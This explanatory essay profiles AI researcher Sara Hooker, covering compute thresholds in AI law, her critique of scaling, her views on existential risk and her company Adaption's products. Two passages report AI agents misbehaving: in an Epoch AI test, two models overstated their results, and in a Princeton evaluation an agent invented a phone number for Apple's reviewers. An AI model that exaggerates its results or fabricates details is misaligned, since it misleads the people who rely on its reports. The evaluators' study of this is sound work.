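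Her remaining argument is that lawmakers can't choose a threshold well unless they know roughly when a dangerous ability will appear, which is hard to predict. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict a model's loss, meaning how badly it guesses the next piece of text. They are much less reliable for specific abilities, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports her argument with a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

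Hooker mentions one exception, code generation, which has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Cyberattacks, among the main risks that worry governments, depend heavily on coding skill, so compute may be a better guide to that risk than her general argument implies.

Hooker's main recommendation is a threshold that adjusts automatically, much as the EU defines its poverty line as 60% of median income. Each year regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked by an index that still includes compute but combines it with other measures, such as tests for particular risks. They could also compare biological models only with other biological models. She also wants governments to standardise how developers count FLOP and to say openly which risks they are concerned about.

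The moving threshold would adjust as the field changed, but a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be in the top 5%. Regulators would also have to examine that 5% even in years when no model was dangerous.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, responded directly to Hooker, who had thanked Heim for feedback on her essay. They too call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect.

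They defend it on practical grounds. Regulators can know a model's compute before anyone trains it, and can check the figure with the company that rents out the chips. A developer can't easily cheat, because cutting compute without changing the method makes the model worse. A threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that computing alone cost about $7 million for a 10^25 training run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run.

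Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, which would determine the safeguards it needs. In their view, the executive order and the EU Act mostly worked this way. The executive order required developers to notify the government, report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. The EU Act requires developers to notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Heim and Koessler complained that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for and misrepresents the existing rules.

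They have a point, since most of these duties are meant to find out whether a model is dangerous. But when the threshold is used as a first filter, a dangerous model below it may never reach the later tests. Heim and Koessler also advised counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That advice is now out of date. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that OpenAI used less pre-training for GPT-5 than for its predecessor and still released a better model, because it put its resources into reasoning. Under a pre-training count, the better model would have looked less risky.

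### How the laws use compute now

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, ending its federal threshold, but the same number appears in state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law's main requirements are that the largest AI companies publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, combines the same computing and revenue thresholds.

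The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and the European Commission can now enforce the rules for such models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

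Legislators have kept fixed thresholds for computing power, against Hooker's advice. California and New York added revenue as a second measure, but revenue is a better indicator of whether a company can afford to comply than of how dangerous its models are.

### The Slow Death of Scaling

*On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker's 2025 essay, reuses much of the evidence from 2024 to make a broader case against scaling. It challenges computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that using more compute has consistently beaten building human knowledge into a program. Her best-known examples are Llama-3 8B, which she says outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters.

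She also uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Hooker had reported in 2024 that the average daily best score there for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. A growing number of larger models scored below the best small one. This comparison somewhat favours small models because it sets the best of them against all larger models, including poor ones.

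The number of parameters is also a bad guide to compute. With the token counts that the developers published, the $6ND$ formula gives:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |

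Llama-3 8B is over 20 times smaller than Falcon, though it still used about a fifth as much compute, which is an impressive saving nonetheless. It used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, a much larger model. Meta trained a smaller model on far more data, which is partly a different way of scaling.

The larger problem is that the winner in both of Hooker's pairs is also the newer model, so the pairs show that methods improved between 2022 and 2024. To show that size no longer helps, she would need to compare large and small models released at the same time and made in much the same way. Her own lab released such a pair in Aya 23, and the larger model clearly beat the smaller one, by 17 points in school maths.

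*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) suggests why the gap persists. Let $L_\infty(N_s)$ be the loss that a small model approaches with unlimited data, and $L_C(N_l)$ the loss that a large model reaches on a limited compute budget. If

$$L_\infty(N_s) - L_C(N_l) > \varepsilon$$

for some small margin $\varepsilon$, then no amount of extra data will let the small model catch up. The study finds that such cases exist, and that part of what the large model learns stays out of the small one's reach. A better architecture might still change that.

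Hooker doesn't really deny this. Her pruning research led her to think that large networks use much of their capacity on rare cases, and in 2024 she called scaling an inefficient way to learn a very small fraction of the data. She may be right, but people often want a powerful model precisely for unusual problems, and they may be willing to pay for it. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) takes the middle position that each additional unit of compute brings a smaller improvement, yet "scale remains productive".

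Better methods are also hard to separate from more compute, because researchers need compute to find and test those methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build this dependence into their forecasts in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, along with compute, and in their model a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. This assumption is unproven, but if it is even partly right, some of the gains that Hooker credits to better methods also depended on scaling.

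The companies have not stopped scaling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing hardware in 2025, a stock growing 2.2-fold a year. It forecast that longer construction times would slow that growth, but that leading labs might still increase their training compute fivefold each year. At that rate, a lab would go from the EU's threshold to California's in about 17 months. This supports Hooker's complaint about fixed thresholds but counts against her view of scaling. Transformer also describes the shortage that held back GPT-5's pre-training as easing.

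Reactions to the essay were mixed. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, noted that it appeared as the largest data-centre companies were committing another $500 billion, and thought Hooker was either early to a great insight or "about to be very publicly wrong". He also highlighted her point that the cost of compute had "marginalized academia" and that industry labs had stopped publishing. That complaint holds whether or not scaling still works. On scaling itself, even the AI-hype sceptics at AI as Normal Technology, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, called it premature to declare model scaling dead.

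### Existential risk

Hooker has also publicly discussed the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, signed it, but Hooker did not. According to *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk* (Brownell, 2023), she told a Toronto panel in June that a statement short enough to read out on stage was not serious policymaking. She wanted researchers to explain AI's present risks and benefits better.

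She told Carnegie Council in July 2024 that it was good that some people worked on existential risk, but that the subject had "dominated the conversation" and might be getting too many resources. She compared it to the study of earthquakes, which society needs some people to do, but not as many as work in medicine or core biology. She found it hard to assign probabilities to long-term risks. Her main concern was misinformation, and she also worried about models that serve some groups and languages badly.

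She gave biological weapons as an example of a weak threat model. She argued that the recipes are already on the internet, and that an attacker's main obstacles are getting supplies and doing the laboratory work. She allowed that models might one day be better than the internet at finding dangerous information. Her objection would also be weaker if a model could guide someone through the laboratory work, and models have become far more capable since she made it.

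People who prioritize extinction risk mostly reject the idea that it competes with present harms. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that taking extinction risk seriously was no reason to stop talking about the damage AI already does. Bengio, who has worked on both, told Obsolete that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety was false. He also gave Hooker feedback on her 2024 essay.

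This only partly answers her, because she was talking about how to divide limited money and attention, and the two do compete for those. The stronger reply is that society can correct a biased model after its release but could not undo a permanent loss of control over AI, so even a small chance of that deserves a lot of work now. Hooker's earthquake comparison doesn't establish how much work. Her complaint about the policy debate also fits 2023 and 2024 better than what came next. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes policymakers moving away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

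## Adaption, her present company, and her honors

Hooker and Sudip Roy publicly announced Adaption in October 2025, shortly after she left Cohere. Roy had worked at Google for seven years as a research scientist. He joined Cohere in 2021 and became its senior director of inference, which means running models after they are trained. At Adaption, Hooker is chief executive and Roy is chief technology officer. She told Kahn that his job is to make GPUs "go extremely fast".

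In a launch post quoted in BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*, Roy wrote that the next breakthrough would come from systems that adapt without the cost of gradient-based methods, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights. Some of Adaption's job ads mentioned "severe compute budgets", which the company thought would force its staff to innovate.

In February 2026 the company announced $50 million in seed funding. Emergence Capital led the round, and Emergence's *Adaption* page dates the partnership to 2025. The other investors were Mozilla Ventures, Fifty Years, Threshold Ventures, Alpha Intelligence Capital, E14 Fund and Neo. Adaption would not give its valuation. It planned to hire researchers and engineers, as well as designers to work on alternatives to the chat bar. The $50 million would not have paid for a frontier model even if Hooker had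 wanted to build one, because Heim and Koessler estimated that one training run at California's threshold would cost more than that.

Other researchers have started companies with similar aims. Kahn mentions Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, who founded Core Automation, and David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, who founded Ineffable Intelligence.

Hooker organises Adaption's work around three "pillars". With adaptive data, AI systems generate and alter the data they need for a problem as they go, instead of learning once from a large fixed dataset. Adaptive intelligence means spending more computation on hard problems than on easy ones. Adaptive interfaces change based on how people use the system.

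### Changing a model's behaviour without changing its weights

A model's weights are normally fixed after training. A company that wants different behaviour can fine-tune the model, usually on thousands or tens of thousands of examples and sometimes for millions of dollars. Or it can write detailed instructions into the prompt, which Hooker calls "prompt acrobatics" because the instructions often stop working when a new version of the model comes out. She wants a third option, a system that adjusts as it answers.

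One method she described to Kahn is "on-the-fly merging". The system keeps a collection of adapters, which are small add-on models that someone has trained separately on small datasets, and chooses among them for each question. Kahn gives only an outline, but a common type of adapter works like this. Each layer of the main model multiplies its input $x$ by a large grid of weights $W$, and the adapter adds a correction from two much thinner grids, $A$ and $B$:

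$$y = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter with 16 rows in $A$ and 16 columns in $B$ has 131,072, or less than 1% as many. If a nurse asked a medical question in Hindi, the system would pick an adapter trained on such questions, add its corrections while the model writes the answer, and remove them afterwards. The next user might get a legal adapter, and $W$ would be the same for both. The word "merging" suggests that the system can also blend several adapters. Hooker's team at Cohere blended whole models for Aya Expanse, but did so permanently, during development.

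The other method, "dynamic decoding", leaves the whole network alone and changes how the system chooses each word. A language model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Dynamic decoding alters the probabilities to suit the task, for instance by adding an adjustment $b_i$ to each score:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}}$$

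Suppose a multiple-choice question requires a single letter, and the model gives "The" a probability of 60%, "B" 30% and "C" 10%. A large negative adjustment to "The" removes it, which leaves "B" with 75% and "C" with 25%. The answer now has the right form, but if the correct answer is "C", the adjustment doesn't help, because it only rules out answers that aren't allowed. Fine-tuning could teach the model the missing fact, but it would also change the model's behaviour on every later question.

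Kahn calls the general approach "gradient-free learning". The name fits what happens when a user asks a question, but developers normally train the adapters themselves with gradient descent. Choosing among ready-made adapters is also not continual learning, because the system stores nothing new from the conversation. Adaption's research on memory for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) addresses continual learning more directly. According to AI Engineer's *AI model training and adaptive data*, the memory system separates narrative memories, which preserve reasoning and context, from "atomic" ones, which hold precise facts. When a fact changes, the system records the new version beside the old one, so it can use current information without losing the history.

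The products Adaption has released so far mostly help customers with fine-tuning, the method Hooker hopes to make unnecessary.

### AutoScientist

In May 2026, Adaption introduced AutoScientist, which fine-tunes models by searching over training data and settings together. The settings include how far each adjustment moves the model's weights and how many times training goes through the data. The data and settings depend on each other. For example, a small, repetitive dataset may need fewer passes than a varied one. AutoScientist trains a model, evaluates it against the user's goal, changes the data and settings, and tries again. The user can download the resulting weights and run them anywhere.

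AI Singapore, a national AI programme, tried Adaption's tools in a 2026 pilot. Adaption reported that its Adaptive Data product generated about 750,000 training samples in five Southeast Asian languages or regional variants within a month. Aya's volunteers took a year to produce just over a quarter as many, though in far more languages and mostly by hand. Adaption also reported that AutoScientist saved engineers 56 hours of choosing settings. Neither figure measures how good the resulting models were.

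A smaller project did test the model. For a challenge entry, a developer used AutoScientist to adapt a model to read evidence such as release notes or code changes and recommend what to do. According to the model's page on FriendliAI, a hosting service, AutoScientist expanded 1,002 real examples into 27,965 and completed five rounds. The adapted model beat the original on 52.56% of held-out tests. The developer calls this "modest but real", but 50% would be a draw, and ruling out chance for a lead that small would take about 1,500 comparisons. The figure is also for the best saved version of the model. If the developer picked that version using the same tests, some of the lead comes from the kind of luck that Hooker's team criticised in Chatbot Arena.

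Adaption subtitled its announcement "Automating the science of model training". Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested something closer to that in October 2026 by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. AutoScientist's task is easier because it searches for a good combination of data and settings within existing methods. Epoch's result is therefore not evidence that AutoScientist fails, but it does suggest that "science" overstates what such a tool does.

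### Invent-a-Dataset

Adaption's most detailed published experiment concerns customers who have no training data. In *Invent a Dataset*, Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026), including Hooker and Roy, present a system that turns a short description into a finished dataset. Shivalika Singh, a joint first author, had also been first author on *Aya Dataset* and *The Leaderboard Illusion* at Cohere.

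The obvious alternative is to ask a large language model for examples, but it tends to repeat itself. When the team asked several models for medical questions one at a time, variety almost disappeared. They measured it with DCScore, which converts each example into a list of numbers and asks how easily one can tell the examples apart:

$$\text{DCScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

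Here $n$ is the number of examples, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between examples $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the score separates near neighbours. The score is $1/n$ if all the examples are identical and close to 1 if they have little in common.

The main experiment used eight descriptions, such as used-car advertisements in Serbian, and asked for between 200 and 20,000 examples. Invent produced each dataset from one request. The five rival models rarely returned enough examples at once, so the team sent them repeated requests, each for as many examples as would fit. A language model then graded the results from 0 to 10. For datasets of 5,000 examples, the averages include these:

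| Generator | Quality | Relevance to the request | Exact duplicate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent | 7.90 | 7.47 | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.76 | 8.86 | 7.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 6.73 | 8.66 | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.26 | 7.51 | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.13 | 7.11 | 10.4% |

Invent's examples were also the most diverse, 19% more so than GLM-5.3's at this size and 37% more so at 20,000 examples. When the descriptions added demands such as a fixed output format, the rivals' diversity fell by 15 to 22%, while Invent's stayed the same.

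Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 scored more than a point higher than Invent on relevance, so some of Invent's variety may come from examples that strayed from the request. The team also put the rival models at a disadvantage by switching off their reasoning and repeating much the same request. A competent engineer would probably ask for a list of topics first and then for examples on each. The experiment shows that Invent beats plain repeated prompting, which many people do use, but it may not beat a well-designed pipeline built on the same models.

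The team went on to fine-tune three open-weight models on medical datasets of 20,000 examples, one dataset from each of five generators. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the answers of the five fine-tuned versions and the original model on medical questions that none of the generators had supplied. The table gives the share of questions on which each version came first:

| Model | Fine-tuned on Invent's data | Original model | Best other version |
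|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 41% | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38% | 44% | below 38% |

The best choice for Qwen was therefore not to fine-tune it. The results for Llama and Gemma are impressive, but counting first places exaggerates the gap. If the four versions trained on the rivals' data give similar answers, they split the first places among themselves, as similar candidates split a vote. Head-to-head comparisons would avoid this problem.

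Adaption also controlled much of the test. Its staff supplied the questions, and AutoScientist used one of the medical datasets to choose the training settings, which the team then applied to all of them. That is fairer than tuning each version by hand, but it gives an advantage to whichever dataset AutoScientist used. The sample prompts suggest another explanation for the result. Claude Opus 5 wrote "How is hypertension diagnosed, and what blood pressure numbers matter?", while Invent's prompt described a 62-year-old man with a dry cough and 30 years of asbestos exposure and asked for a comparison of two lung diseases. Harder prompts teach a model to write fuller answers, which may well be medically better, but AI judges are also known to score longer answers higher.

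Regardless of its quality, Invent has a legal advantage over the proprietary models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Those companies forbid customers to train models on their models' output, although many customers seem to do it anyway. Hooker's lab at Cohere had faced the same kind of restriction. Adaption expressly allows commercial training on Invent's output. The terms for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also permit this.

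Invent can't yet produce records of an agent using tools or working through a long task. Singh and colleagues doubt that such records are worth training into a model's weights, because they go out of date when the agent's surroundings change.

### The cost of agents that do not learn

In a talk on agents at the Fortune Brainstorm Tech conference in June 2026, Hooker argued that companies were paying repeatedly for the same errors because the agents they deployed did not learn from their mistakes (Goldman, 2026, *Why are AI bills exploding?*). She also estimated that "probably 90% of problems are very easy" and did not need a massive model.

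If that estimate is right, using a model with 8 billion parameters for the easy 90% and one with 70 billion for the rest would cut total computation by about four fifths compared with using the larger model for everything. That assumes answers of equal length and a system that can tell easy questions from hard ones in advance, which is difficult. Rodrigo Liang, chief executive of the chip company SambaNova, agreed on stage that there was room for more efficient models but said scale still mattered for now. He wanted to cut costs with better chips for large models. Both executives' companies sell solutions to the problems they described. Goldman gives no figure from Hooker for what share of a typical bill comes from repeated errors, and bills would rise anyway as companies used more agents.

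An experiment by a group that included Hooker shows that most of the cost of running an AI agent can go on a very easy task. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and see the app through review. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

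This fits Hooker's argument well, including the forgotten credentials. But the agent also changed its approach during the run to use fewer tokens, without being told to, which cut the cost considerably. A model with fixed weights can evidently adjust within a task, so Hooker's complaint applies better to what it carries over from one task to the next.

The experiment was the first in CRUX, a project led from Princeton University by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, among others. Its 18 authors proposed "open-world evaluations" to complement benchmarks, the standard automatically marked tests. They argued that benchmarks can overstate ability, because developers can train for any task precise enough to mark automatically, and can also understate it when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA. An open-world evaluation gives an agent one long task, or a few, usually in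 a real setting. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and researchers then read through the records of what it did. In the App Store test, they found that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass mark alone would not have shown.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that a single success proves that something is possible but not that it is reliable, and that such tests can't rank models. They see the tests mainly as an early warning. They told Apple four weeks before publishing because agents might soon be able to flood the App Store with spam apps.

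### Honors and advisory posts

Fortune included Hooker in its 2023 list of 13 AI innovators, and TIME put her on its TIME100 AI list in 2024. She received both honors while at Cohere For AI, before Adaption existed. She has also served on World Economic Forum councils and on the research advisory board of Kaggle, a Google-owned website that hosts machine learning competitions.
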